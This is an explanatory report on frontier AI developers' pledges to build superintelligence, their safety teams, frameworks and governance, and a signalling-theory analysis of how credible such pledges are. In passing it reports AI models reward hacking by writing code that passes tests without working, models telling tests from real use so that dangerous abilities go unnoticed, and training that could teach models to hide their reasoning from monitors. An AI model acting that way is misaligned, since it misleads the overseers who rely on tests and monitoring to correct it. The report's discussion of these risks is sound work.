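# Corporate pledges to build superintelligence and what safety teams change in company decisions

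## Superintelligence, frontier developers and what safety teams do

A superintelligence is an AI system that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. Several of the largest AI companies intend to build one. Some of their leaders warn that it could do enormous harm, and point to safety teams, published rules and unusual corporate structures as ways to keep it under control.

Frontier developers are companies that train models at or near the highest capability available at the time. As of December 2026, the main ones are Anthropic, OpenAI, Google (through Google DeepMind), Meta and xAI in the United States, and Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai in China.

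### What the terms mean

Many writers start from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, which *AI as IA* (2025) quotes: a mind of any kind that thinks far better than people do in "virtually all domains of interest". AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat the best human Go players, does not meet this definition because it can only play Go.

There is less agreement on how far above humans the system has to be. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at a research institute that wants a worldwide halt, defines superintelligence as AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. *From AGI to ASI* (2026), by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, mostly at Google DeepMind, sets a much higher bar, requiring a system that reliably beats tens of thousands of well-coordinated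 experts who spend ten years on a single problem with 2010 technology, and that needs perhaps a tenth of the time. Genewein and colleagues concede that a system only at expert level across a broad range of tasks would arguably be a form of superintelligence too.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means the stage before superintelligence, a system roughly as capable as a person across most intellectual work, but definitions vary. Genewein and colleagues use the median human as the standard. Google DeepMind's safety researchers, in an April 2025 research agenda summarised by the Future of Life Institute, used something close to the 99th percentile of skilled adults. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) lists several more definitions, including a system that can do most human professions as well as a typical worker and one that matches people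 on ten separate components of cognition. Two companies, or two teams at one company, can therefore promise safe AGI and mean different systems.

Alignment is the work of making an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend. It is hard partly because a model's behaviour comes from training, which adjusts hundreds of billions or trillions of numbers called weights, rather than from code written line by line. Scher and colleagues stress that no one can open up a trained model and set its goals by hand. Alignment is also only part of safety, because a model that does exactly what its user wants is still dangerous if the user wants a biological weapon.

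### Why a company might build what it calls dangerous

Scher and colleagues collect some of the warnings from heads of AI companies. Dario Amodei of Anthropic has put the chance of something going catastrophically wrong "on the scale of human civilization" at 10 to 25 percent. Sam Altman of OpenAI has called superintelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". Elon Musk of xAI has given similar warnings.

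All three run companies that build advanced AI. One reason is the benefits they expect. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, holds that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. But a hope of cures explains only why somebody should build the technology. The usual reasoning for why a worried company should do it goes in three steps:

1. Someone will build powerful AI whether or not any particular company takes part.
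2. How dangerous it turns out to be depends on who builds it and how.
3. A developer that takes the danger seriously should therefore be at the frontier, rather than leave the frontier to developers that care less.

Askell and Carlsmith, in *Claude's Constitution*, the document Anthropic uses to shape its models' values, state the first and third steps in nearly this form and call the result a "calculated bet". They add that commercial revenue pays for research on frontier models and gives Anthropic influence over policy and industry norms. Amodei (2026) treats the second step most fully in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, arguing that the size of the risk depends on what safeguards developers install, how carefully they train, and whether they hold a model back when something looks wrong.

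Amodei also describes a "race to the top," in which one careful company is supposed to improve the others. When a recruit joins Anthropic because of a responsible practice, Amodei asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. He reports that those companies soon become more interested in the practice. He grants that this works best for the leading company, and that being in the lead also speeds up the field.

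According to Scher and colleagues, Musk has given reasoning similar to Anthropic's, indicating that he takes part in the race because it would happen without him. They describe the companies as stuck in a collective action problem, in which each might prefer that everyone slow down but none gains by slowing down alone.

### How a model reaches the public, and where a safety team could step in

Developing a new model starts with compute, the computing power used to train, test and run models. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the compute in the largest training runs has grown about fourfold a year over the past decade, because each year chips deliver about 1.5 times as much compute per dollar and companies spend about 2.5 times as much on them. Better algorithms also make each unit of compute roughly three times as effective every year. Together, these three factors increase effective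 compute about tenfold a year.

A model gets most of its general knowledge from pretraining, in which it predicts the next fragment of text across an enormous collection of documents and each error slightly adjusts its weights. Scaling decisions include whether to start, continue, pause or enlarge this training, and whether to buy compute for it. A safety team could argue for waiting, for a smaller run, or for better protection of the weights, since anyone who copies them has the model. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei's November 2026 disclosure that Anthropic had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve the security of its weights and the quality of its alignment.

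The next stage is reinforcement learning. The model attempts tasks, a human or automatic grader scores the attempts, and training makes the behaviour behind high scores more likely. A safety team can change what earns the score at this stage. If a grader checks only whether software passes its tests, the model can earn a high score by writing software that passes them without working properly. Scher and colleagues list this behaviour, known as reward hacking, among the faults that persist despite developers' best efforts.

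The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that capability gains come increasingly from techniques that developers apply after the initial training, though more pretraining still helps. A company that pauses pretraining can therefore keep making its existing models more capable.

Next, or at the same time, specialists test what the model can do and how it behaves under pressure. The same report warns that reliable testing has become harder because models more often distinguish tests from real use, and a dangerous ability can go undetected.

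The release decision covers whether and when to make the finished model available, to whom, and with what safeguards. Most developers sell access through an app or a programming interface, which lets them add restrictions later or withdraw the model. Some publish the weights, which nobody can then recall. Refusal is only one of a safety team's options, and often not the likely one. In 2025, several companies released models with additional safeguards after tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop weapons. Anthropic took a blunter step on 30 November 2026, when it paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety measures could keep up, as Eadicicco (2026) reported that day in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

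Developers use models internally, sometimes for AI research, before any customer has access to them. A rule that applies only at public release does not cover that period.

### Four kinds of safety team

Companies rename, merge and close their safety teams often enough that it helps to sort them by task.

Long-term alignment researchers study how to control systems more capable than today's. The Future of Life Institute's summary of Anthropic's research programme includes mechanistic interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings, and scalable oversight, the search for ways to supervise a system on work its supervisors cannot easily check. Google DeepMind's agenda combines better training with security measures meant to catch a misaligned model if that training fails. These researchers normally advise, so their influence depends on whether other teams adopt their methods. They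 also rely on the company for staff and compute.

Teams that test for dangerous capabilities measure whether a model could, for instance, automate AI research or give serious help to someone making a chemical weapon. They come closest to being able to block a release, because their findings can trigger a written rule. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, though, an internal panel called the Safety Advisory Group recommends what to do next, such as deploying the model, evaluating it further or strengthening its safeguards. The company's leadership can approve or reject the recommendation, so a bad test result stops a model only if executives agree. A committee of the board oversees their decision.

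Product safety teams deal with models already in use. OpenAI (2025) says its teams write the usage policies, monitor how people use the models, take enforcement action and pass what they learn back to the research teams. The tools Anthropic (2026) describes include limits on who gets access, automatic filters that screen requests and answers in real time, slower checks afterwards, and a procedure for patching newly found ways around the rules. Such a team can usually block a request or a user, but someone else normally decides whether to block the model itself.

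The remaining kind of team prepares society for advanced AI or advises on policy. It may study effects on jobs, brief legislators or draft proposals like those in Amodei's November essay, which would legally require risk assessments, outside audits and limits on the pace of development. Its role is advisory, and much of its advice goes to people outside the company. If it ever restrains a release, it will probably do so through a law that binds its employer and everyone else.

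### Frameworks, system cards and company boards

Capability testers work under a safety framework, a developer's published policy that ties levels of dangerous capability to required safeguards. OpenAI's framework has two levels. A model with "High" capability could amplify existing routes to severe harm and needs sufficient safeguards before release. A model with "Critical" capability could open new routes to severe harm and needs safeguards during development, regardless of release plans. At least on paper, the Critical level therefore constrains scaling as well as release.

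Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives the final say to the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer, whose duties include approving decisions to develop or deploy models. This appears to give the officer a veto, although the policy's section on procedure does not specify what happens if the two disagree. Any such veto would belong to the officer rather than to a team.

The Future of Life Institute's late 2025 comparison of eight companies listed a framework for each of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, but none for DeepSeek, Z.ai or Alibaba Cloud. Companies can also rewrite their own frameworks. Anthropic's went through four versions between February and May 2026, though some of the changes were minor. Laws have begun to address developers' practices too. In May 2026, OpenAI published a separate document to show how its practices fit California's Transparency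 in Frontier AI Act and the code of practice under the European Union's AI Act (OpenAI, 2026).

A system card is a document that a developer publishes when it releases one or a few models, reporting their tests, risks and safeguards at that time. Anthropic now also issues Risk Reports every three to six months. These cover all its public models and any internal ones that pose significantly greater risks, and they must explain why the company thinks the benefits justify the risks. Both documents help outsiders check decisions that the company itself makes.

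Executives answer to a board, and what the board may put ahead of profit depends partly on the company's legal form. A public benefit corporation, such as Anthropic, is a for-profit company whose charter names a public benefit. In Delaware, where many large American companies incorporate, its directors must balance that benefit against shareholders' financial interests and the interests of other people the company materially affects. This duty gives directors a lot of discretion, and only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue to enforce it.

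In principle, nonprofit control goes further. A nonprofit has no shareholders, and its directors owe their loyalty to its purpose, so if it can appoint and remove a company's board, it can make the company give up profit. OpenAI has combined the two since October 2025, with the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation controlling a public benefit corporation.

Anthropic has added something different, a body of trustees called the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Under the scaling policy, the trust and the board normally learn of a Risk Report after it has been approved. They must explicitly approve the decision when the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that other developers' models already pose much of the danger. That argument is close to the first step of the reasoning for building AI at all, applied to a single model. This is the only case in which the policy doesn't leave the decision to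 the two executives.

In almost every other case, the people who run the company can listen to the safety team and proceed anyway. A company can have a safety team, a safety framework and a public benefit charter and still train and release exactly what its competitors would. This leaves open whether a company's publicly stated mission changes its release and scaling decisions, or whether a company without one would have made the same decisions in the same market and under the same laws.

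## What companies have promised about superintelligence and safety

We need to know what a company promised before we can judge whether its mission changed a decision. Some promises are specific enough for an outsider to tell if the company breaks them, but many are too vague. The checkable ones tend to have a number, a date, a named owner and a way to verify the result. It also matters how the company defines superintelligence and whether it presents safety as the goal, a condition on reaching the goal, one team's job, or an afterthought.

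### OpenAI from 2023 to 2026

OpenAI made its most specific promise on 5 July 2023, when it announced in *Introducing Superalignment* a team that would work out how to control AI systems "much smarter than us". Ilya Sutskever, then its chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment, would lead the team. They gave themselves four years to solve the core technical problems, and OpenAI pledged a fifth of the compute it had secured by then. It said that superintelligence could arrive within the decade and could lead to human extinction. Existing alignment methods depend on people judging a model's work, and OpenAI expected these methods to fail once models were much smarter than the people judging them.

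The plan was to build an AI system that could do alignment research about as well as a human, then use large amounts of compute to have it do much of the remaining work. The team would use AI to help people evaluate other AI, and automate the search for bad behaviour and for warning signs inside models. It would also train some models to be misaligned on purpose, to see whether its methods caught them.

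OpenAI even described what would count as success: evidence and arguments that convince the machine learning and safety community. That is a loose test, since nobody speaks for that community, but most of the later promises have no test at all. The compute figure was looser than it looked. A person familiar with the team's work told Fortune (2024) that OpenAI never explained whether it meant 20 percent in each of the four years, 5 percent a year, or very little until the final year. (Fortune's sources agreed that the team never got close to 20 percent.)

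The pledge also covered only compute secured by July 2023. If OpenAI's total compute had then grown fourfold a year, as the compute used in the largest training runs has, the pledged amount would have fallen to 5 percent of the total after one year and just over 1 percent after two.

Eighteen months later, the emphasis had moved from preparing for superintelligence to building it. In January 2025, Altman wrote in *Reflections* that OpenAI was confident it knew how to build AGI and was beginning to aim for "superintelligence in the true sense of the word". He did not define the phrase. His approach to safety was to release models gradually, learn from how people use them and improve them as problems appear. This works when people notice a model's mistakes and can undo them, but OpenAI had created the Superalignment team because it doubted that people could reliably spot the mistakes of a system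 much smarter than they are.

OpenAI took a graver tone in November 2025. *AI progress and recommendations* (2025) called the risks of superintelligent systems "potentially catastrophic" and said that no one should deploy such systems without being able to "robustly align and control them". This is a strict condition, but it applies only to deployment, which leaves out training and possibly internal use. OpenAI also did not say who would decide whether a system met it. The company asked whether the whole field should slow down as AI gets closer to improving itself, and suggested that safety research could help answer that question. The document gives dates only for its forecasts of what AI will be able to do.

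OpenAI published two more statements in April 2026. One was a policy paper by its global affairs team, which came out on 6 April, according to Fortune (2026). It defined superintelligence as AI "capable of outperforming the smartest humans even when they are assisted by AI", in a passage quoted in *OpenAI #16* by the AI commentator thezvi. This threshold rises as AI improves, because better AI also makes the humans it assists more capable. The paper acknowledged a risk of losing control over increasingly powerful systems. Its proposals included a public wealth fund, a four-day workweek and higher capital gains taxes, as The Decoder reported. It also proposed audits of AI systems and plans for containing dangerous ones that are already loose.

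Most of these proposals were for governments to carry out. OpenAI's own commitments in *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) were smaller, and none of them limits what the company may build. It offered policy research grants of up to $100,000 and up to $1 million in credit for using its models, and it planned a series of discussions in Washington. By 9 June, it had received more than 400 responses and was reviewing possible grant recipients.

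Three weeks after the policy paper, Altman (2026), in *Our principles*, listed democratization, empowerment, universal prosperity, resilience and adaptability as the five principles behind OpenAI's mission. He discussed catastrophic risk and alignment mostly under resilience, where he emphasized society adapting to each new level of AI and added that OpenAI also needs to make safe systems. Most importantly for scaling decisions, he expected that there would be periods when OpenAI must work with governments and other developers to solve serious safety problems "before proceeding further with our work". This sounds like a pause, but Altman did not say what would trigger it or who would call it. Under adaptability, he reserved the right to change the principles and promised to be open about when, how and why.

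OpenAI's 2018 Charter was firmer on some points than Altman's 2026 list. Euronews (2026) found the same mission in both documents, but only the Charter explicitly included building AGI safely and beneficially as part of it. The Charter also had a "merge-and-assist" clause, under which OpenAI might stop competing with another developer and start helping it. Altman's list mentions collaboration but includes no promise to stop competing.

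The newest statement, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, appeared on 30 November 2026. In it, Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, wrote that there should be limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they want AI developers to agree on those limits and to require safeguards before each increase in capability. The proposal goes further than the earlier statements because it would limit capability itself.

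OpenAI's November limits also seem to depend on what competitors do. In October, Altman had described to employees three ways the industry might handle superintelligence, according to The Information's *Altman Describes Three Endgames for AI*. Huxiu's *Sam Altman内部讨论超级智能治理三条路径 并称OpenAI不能主动失去竞争优势* (2026), a Chinese account of the same meeting, lists them as an international inspectorate modelled on the nuclear one, a merger of the leading developers, and a single company far enough ahead to stop everyone else. Altman favoured the inspectorate and rejected the dominant company. He also said that OpenAI could not give up its competitive position while waiting for others to agree. If that is still his view, the November limits will bind OpenAI only after its rivals accept them too.

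### The word "safely" in OpenAI's tax filings

American charities describe their mission in an annual tax return, and the tax authority can use that description to judge whether they still deserve their tax exemption. *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement* (Willison, 2026) collects the mission wording from every OpenAI filing for 2016 through 2024.

In 2016 OpenAI wanted to "help the world build safe AI technology" and to share its plans openly. It removed the sentence about openness in 2018. In 2021 the company said it would develop and deploy safe AI itself, and in 2022 it added the word "safely". For 2023, OpenAI's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* still gave its mission as building AI that "safely benefits humanity, unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". The 2024 return replaced all of this with a single sentence, in which OpenAI pledges to ensure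 that AGI "benefits all of humanity".

Ebrahim, who studies nonprofit accountability at Tufts University, noticed the change after the 2024 return became public in November 2025. He takes it as an explicit signal that OpenAI now puts profit ahead of safety, but the history of the wording makes that reading less certain. Months before the return came out, Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter* (2025), from a coalition that opposed OpenAI's restructuring, quoted nearly the same short sentence from the company's articles of incorporation. OpenAI therefore appears to have replaced a longer description with its existing legal purpose. The word "safely" had lasted only two years, although the earlier versions all mentioned safe AI in some form.

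The loss of the words about financial return matters more. They were in every filing from 2016 to 2023, and OpenAI dropped them while it was becoming a company that could raise money from ordinary investors.

The mission's wording has since gained more legal weight. When the attorneys general of California and Delaware let OpenAI restructure in October 2025, they required the new corporation's directors to consider only the mission when deciding on safety and security. Not For Private Gain (2026) describes this as the most important concession the two officials won. Ebrahim worries that a mission that doesn't mention safety gives outsiders little to hold the directors to. The goal of AGI that benefits all of humanity probably does rule out causing a catastrophe, but it gives much less guidance on whether to delay a model for another month of testing.

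### What OpenAI writes about when it writes about safety

The tax filings offer only a few sentences a year. Wilfley, Ai and Sanfilippo (2026) studied OpenAI's language more broadly in *Competing Visions of Ethical AI*. They collected 424 articles from the company's website, along with research publications, covering December 2015 to July 2025. They grouped related words into 75 concepts, counting "safe", "safety" and "safely" as one, and tallied each concept by year. They then used software to cluster phrases with similar meanings, and read the articles and papers that mention ethics to see how the word was used.

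Their yearly counts for the website articles include these:

| Concept | 2019 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 (to July) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | 121 | 64 | 384 | 687 | 322 |
| Risk | 19 | 45 | 203 | 386 | 199 |
| Alignment | 5 | 57 | 37 | 40 | 18 |
| Ethics | 2 | 0 | 1 | 7 | 3 |

Only 16 of the 424 articles contain any form of the word "ethics", and 11 of those use it once. The article that uses it most is about a new compliance officer whose previous job title included the word. OpenAI had filed 52 research articles under the heading "Ethics & Safety", but only seven of them use the word in the text. The word is more common in the company's research publications, appearing in 31 of 180. Two of the three papers that use it most had co-authors from outside OpenAI, which suggests that audience and collaborators influence the vocabulary.

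The counts are raw totals, so part of the rise in "safety" may just mean that OpenAI published more. Comparing the two words within the same year avoids this problem. In 2022, OpenAI's articles mentioned safety and alignment about equally often. By 2024, they mentioned safety seventeen times as often as alignment, even though OpenAI had announced the Superalignment team in between. "Alignment" refers to a fairly specific technical problem, while "safety" can cover anything from child protection to human extinction, so a company that mentions safety more often may not be talking more about alignment.

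Word counts can also mislead. Wilfley and colleagues point out that "policy" spikes in 2017 because, in reinforcement learning, the word means the rule a system uses to choose its actions, not government policy.

They conclude that OpenAI engages in significant ethics washing, meaning that it uses ethical language for its reputation without letting that language constrain what it does. Their data cannot establish the lack of constraint, because they looked at what OpenAI published and did not compare it with what the company decided. They recommend that comparison for future research. It matters because a company's language can be inconsistent. Use of "safety" on OpenAI's website peaked in 2024, the same year covered by the tax return that dropped the word from the company's mission.

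### Safe, personal and humanist superintelligence

Sutskever left OpenAI in 2024 and co-founded Safe Superintelligence, which says it has "one goal and one product: a safe superintelligence". Its public statement is a few paragraphs long and does not define superintelligence. The company wants to make its AI more capable as quickly as it can while always keeping safety ahead, but it does not say how it would measure that lead.

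Its promise to make only one product is easier to check, because selling anything else, such as a chatbot, would be public. With nothing to sell along the way, the company also has one less reason to release a model early, and it says its business model insulates safety from short-term commercial pressure. It still has investors, though, and describes them as aligned with its goal without giving the terms of their investment.

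In *Personal Superintelligence*, a letter of 30 July 2025, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg described a very different product, an AI that knows its user deeply, helps them reach their goals and perhaps sees what they see through a pair of glasses. He set no threshold for how intelligent it would have to be. Its distinguishing feature is that its user directs it. He contrasted it with the plans of unnamed others, who in his account want to automate all valuable work centrally and leave people to live on the proceeds.

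Near the end of his statement, Zuckerberg wrote that superintelligence will raise "novel safety concerns" and that Meta will have to be rigorous about reducing the risks and careful about which models it publishes openly. The next sentence begins with "Still" and returns to empowerment. The statement comes about as close as any of these to treating safety as an afterthought, but it did mark a change from a year earlier, when he had argued that open models were inherently safer than closed ones. Nolan (2025), in *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be ‘careful about what we choose to open-source’*, read the new wording as a sign that Meta might scale back its open releases. Meta could also do so for competitive reasons, since a company that publishes its best model gives it to its rivals.

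Microsoft's stated plan is the most cautious. On 6 November 2025, Mustafa Suleyman, who runs its AI division, announced a superintelligence team that he would lead. In *Towards Humanist Superintelligence*, Suleyman (2025) gave conventional definitions: AGI matches people at all tasks, and superintelligence goes far beyond that. But he said Microsoft would build something narrower. Humanist superintelligence would serve people, have limited autonomy and mostly stay within particular domains, which he expects to make it easier to align and contain.

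Suleyman's main example was a medical system that had solved 85 percent of a set of very hard diagnostic cases, on which human doctors reach about 20 percent at best. Neither this system nor AlphaGo would count as superintelligence by Bostrom's definition. Alongside applications in medicine and clean energy, Suleyman wants everyone to have a companion that helps them learn, plan and cope with daily life. It is hard to see how such a companion could be confined to a particular domain.

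Suleyman wrote that no developer or safety researcher he had met had a reassuring answer to how one could guarantee that superintelligence is safe. He told Albergotti (2025), in *Microsoft superintelligence team promises to keep humans in charge*, that accelerating at all costs would be a "crazy suicide mission". Albergotti reported that Microsoft would put human control ahead of maximum capability. That is a real trade-off, and it would be visible if Microsoft announced that it had given up a capability to preserve human control. Suleyman's essay sets no rule for when the company must give one up.

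Another difficulty is that Suleyman builds safety into the term. In a shorter announcement, *MAI’s Superintelligence Team is built to pursue a bold new vision*, Suleyman (2025) defined humanist superintelligence as advanced AI designed to remain controllable and aligned. If one of Microsoft's systems turned out to be neither, the company could say that it had failed to build humanist superintelligence, or that it had never tried to build any other kind. "Safe superintelligence" has the same ambiguity. Both names describe an intention, but people can easily hear them as describing a property the product already has.

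The US government uses the word much more broadly. An executive order of 29 September 2026 told federal agencies to use "Super Intelligence" for all AI but did not change the legal definition, as the law firm Arnold & Porter explained that November in *What's In A Name?*. By October, The Information was describing the administration's new system for policing "superintelligence" developers, including OpenAI. Under this usage, a company can be called a superintelligence developer without having built or planned anything smarter than a person.

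### Anthropic, Google DeepMind, xAI and Alibaba

Some companies have made their commitments mainly in research agendas and safety frameworks. In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute compared these commitments and those of OpenAI, Meta, DeepSeek and Z.ai, using the companies' published documents and survey answers. It checked whether each company had an explicit strategy for keeping AGI aligned or under control, and a quantitative safety plan, meaning numerical bounds on the risk that alignment or control fails.

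The Institute found neither a quantitative plan nor an explicit strategy at any of the eight companies. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had research and planning that they regularly updated, while Meta and xAI had started to engage with the subject. Z.ai said in the survey that it was developing a strategy. The Institute found no public policy at DeepSeek or Alibaba Cloud on existential risk, the risk of human extinction or a similarly permanent disaster.

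The missing risk bound and the missing strategy deserve different weight. Nobody yet has an accepted method for calculating the chance that an AI system escapes control, so a company that published a precise bound might only be pretending to know it. A company could write down a strategy without such a method. It could also have a strategy that it keeps private, but then outsiders can't compare it with what the company does.

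Anthropic's documents are among the more concrete. In 2023 the company described three possible futures, depending on how difficult alignment turns out to be, and listed research for dealing with them. In 2025 Dario Amodei set a target of having interpretability tools that can "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. That target is close to measurable, although checking it requires knowing how many problems there are. The Institute's 2025 summary also recorded Anthropic's commitment to pause training or deployment if a model reached a dangerous capability before the safeguards were ready. Anthropic has since rewritten the policy behind that commitment several times, so the summary is no longer a reliable guide to its terms.

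According to Huxiu, Anthropic updated its safety roadmap on 19 October 2026 and said it would produce a policy framework on the pace of AI research by 15 January 2027, its next deadline. Its stated reason was that AI that automates research could increase capabilities faster than people can govern them.

In their April 2025 agenda, Google DeepMind's safety researchers identify four kinds of risk. They focus on misuse and misalignment, and leave mistakes and wider structural problems to other approaches. They propose basing deployment decisions on a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence. Such a case could show that the model is incapable of serious harm, or that safeguards would catch attempts to cause it. This is a proposal from researchers, but the company's formal commitments are in its Frontier Safety Framework. A September 2025 revision of the framework added harmful manipulation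 as a risk and extended some safeguards to large-scale internal use.

The framework includes a commitment to pause development or deployment if safeguards cannot manage the risk, and the Institute found similar commitments at OpenAI and Meta. Its entry for xAI records only that dangerous capabilities trigger stronger safeguards, but xAI's August 2025 framework has numerical thresholds for a few critical risks. Such a threshold is useful if it measures the right danger and someone other than the developer can run the test.

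OpenAI's survey answers include one promise that bears directly on training. Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and OpenAI said it was committed to keeping those steps as easy to monitor as possible. It had also joined other researchers in urging developers not to train against the content of those steps, since that could teach a model to hide its reasoning. Keeping the promise might mean giving up a training method that improves performance. Unlike most of the statements about superintelligence, the promise applies to models that already exist.

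### How checkable the promises are

Most of the promises lack at least two of the four things that would make them easy to check.

| Company and date | What superintelligence means | Where safety stands | Main promise | Number, date, owner and check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July 2023 | AI much smarter than people | Goal of a team | Solve the core technical problems of alignment | 20% of compute secured so far; four years; Sutskever and Leike; must convince the research community |
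| OpenAI, November 2025 | No definition | Condition on deployment | No one should deploy it without robust alignment and control | None |
| OpenAI, April 2026 | AI that beats the smartest people even when they have AI help | One of several policy goals | Policy proposals and research grants | Grants up to $100,000; nothing comparable for safety |
| OpenAI, November 2026 | Capability relative to people | Limit on capability | Seek shared limits, with safeguards before each step up | Altman and Brockman; depends on agreement among developers |
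| Safe Superintelligence | No definition | Part of the product | Make one product and keep safety ahead | No measure of "ahead"; a second product would be visible |
| Meta, July 2025 | A personal assistant, with no threshold | Afterthought | Reduce risks and take care over open releases | Zuckerberg; no number, date or check |
| Suleyman for Microsoft, November 2025 | Far beyond human performance, but limited and mostly specialised | Part of the definition | Put human control first | Suleyman; no number or date for safety |
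| Anthropic, 2025 and October 2026 | None in the Future of Life Institute comparison | Condition on training and deployment | Better detection of model problems; a framework on the pace of research | 2027 for detection; 15 January 2027 for the framework |
| Google DeepMind, 2025 | Its agenda defines AGI, at about the 99th percentile of skilled adults | Condition on development and deployment | Pause if safeguards are inadequate | Capability thresholds; no date |
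| xAI, August 2025 | None in the comparison | Condition that triggers safeguards | Strengthen safeguards at set thresholds | Numerical thresholds for a few risks |
| Alibaba Cloud, November 2025 | None in the comparison | No public policy found | None found | None found |

Only the 2023 Superalignment pledge has all four, though its number was ambiguous and its check was informal. Its four-year deadline falls in July 2027. Anthropic's deadline comes first, in January, and anyone can easily check then whether the company has published a framework. Learning whether the framework slows any research that Anthropic would otherwise have done will take longer.

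## What a pledge can prove, according to theories of signalling and organisations

A company can make a promise specific enough to check without meaning to keep it. Until the deadline, investors, recruits and regulators have to guess whether the company is sincere. Economists have modelled such guesses since the 1970s, and sociologists have studied what happens to policies inside organisations after leaders announce them.

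Economic models of signalling usually divide speakers into types. Here, a sincere company would give up some profit for safety, while an insincere one would not but wants people to believe it would. Real companies fall somewhere in between, and their employees often disagree with one another.

### What talk alone can convey

Economists call a statement cheap talk if the speaker loses nothing when it is false. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) set out the standard model. A sender knows something that a receiver does not, and sends a message. The receiver, who knows what the sender would like them to believe, then takes an action that affects them both.

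*Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) explains the model with a job applicant, Sally, who knows whether her ability is high or low. The employer has a demanding job and an easy one. If Sally would be unhappy in the wrong job, she has no reason to lie, and the employer can believe her. If the demanding job pays better and she wants it regardless of her ability, she will claim high ability, so the employer learns nothing from the claim.

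A developer talking to regulators about safety mostly benefits from looking safe whether or not it is. Recruitment is a little different, because a company that has no use for alignment researchers gains little by hiring people who will leave when they find that out. A detailed job advertisement may therefore reveal more than a mission statement.

Crawford and Sobel focused mainly on cases where the two sides' interests partly agree. Suppose a model's true safety lies between 0 and 1, and a regulator starts out thinking every value is equally likely. The developer knows the value and wants the regulator to believe a figure 0.1 higher. The regulator cannot trust exact figures, because the developer would inflate them, and would inflate them further if the regulator marked them down.

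But the regulator can trust a vaguer message about whether the value is below or above 0.3. The regulator's best guess is 0.15 after hearing "below" and 0.65 after hearing "above". A developer whose model is at 0.25 would like the regulator to believe 0.35. It truthfully reports "below", because 0.15 is closer to 0.35 than 0.65 is. The regulator couldn't trust even this message if developers wanted to exaggerate by 0.25 or more.

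Some of the vagueness in companies' promises may have an innocent explanation, because people can sometimes believe a vague statement when they could not believe a precise one. But a company can also be vague so that no one can show it broke its promise, and readers can't tell from the wording alone which reason applies.

In these models, listeners can always ignore everything a speaker says, and if they do, the speaker has no reason to say anything meaningful. Farrell and Rabin find this absurd when the two sides want the same thing. In practice, they argue, people start from the literal meaning and ask why the speaker would want them to believe it. They also think that people lie less than they should according to game theory. A pledge that an insincere company would also make may still be true, but it gives an observer little reason to change their mind.

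*Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* describes a range from cheap talk, where speakers can lie freely, to verifiable disclosure, where they can withhold information but cannot lie. A blog post about values is close to cheap talk, and a test result that outsiders can reproduce is close to verifiable disclosure.

### When a cost separates sincere companies from insincere ones

If talk fails, a company can show its sincerity by doing something that an insincere company would find too expensive. Spence (1973) worked this out for education in *Job Market Signaling*. In his example, some workers produce 1 and others produce 2, and employers cannot tell them apart. A level of education y costs the less productive workers y and the more productive ones y/2. Employers pay 2 to anyone who reaches a required level and 1 to everyone else, so reaching it raises a worker's pay by 1. If the required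 level is between 1 and 2, reaching it costs the less productive workers more than 1 and the more productive ones less than 1. Only the more productive workers get the education, so employers are right to believe that workers who have it produce more.

The same condition applies to companies. A pledge separates sincere companies from insincere ones if the gain from being believed is larger than what a sincere company loses by pledging and smaller than what an insincere one loses.

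Suppose that a company, sincere or not, gains 10 from being fully believed and 5 from being half believed, and that an observer starts out thinking it is as likely to be sincere as not. Announcing a safety team reduces either type's gain by 1. If the observer takes silence as a sign of insincerity, both types announce, because each gains 4 by announcing and nothing by staying silent, so the observer learns nothing from the announcement. Spence found the same possibility in the job market, where employers can keep requiring a qualification even though everyone has it and they learn nothing from it.

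Suppose a company can make an audited commitment to hold back any model that fails certain tests. A sincere company loses 6 by making it, mostly through delays it was fairly willing to accept anyway. An insincere company would lose 14, because the auditors would block releases it badly wants. The sincere company still comes out 4 ahead, so it makes the commitment, while the insincere one would end up 4 behind and doesn't.

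After seeing a company act, an observer can use Bayes' rule to update the chance that it is sincere. The new chance is the share of companies that are sincere and act, divided by the share that act. For the announcement, this is 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5), or 50 percent. For the audited commitment, it is 0.5 / (0.5 + 0), or 100 percent. The last row of the table adds a case in which a few sincere companies cannot afford the commitment and some insincere ones underestimate its cost.

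| What the company does | Sincere companies that do it | Insincere companies that do it | Belief that it is sincere if it acts | Belief if it does not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Announces a safety team | 100% | 100% | 50% | No company stays silent |
| Makes an audited commitment | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Makes the same commitment, with some mistakes | 90% | 20% | 82% | 11% |

These results depend on how much being believed is worth. If it rises to 20 while the costs stay the same, some insincere companies will also make the commitment, until the observer's belief falls to 70 percent and imitation brings no net gain. At 30, being half believed is worth 15, which is enough for every insincere company to make the commitment, so it proves nothing. A signal that worked when AI companies were small may therefore stop working as more money comes to depend on their reputations. If being believed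 is worth less than 6, even sincere companies will not make the commitment, so observers should not treat its absence as evidence of insincerity.

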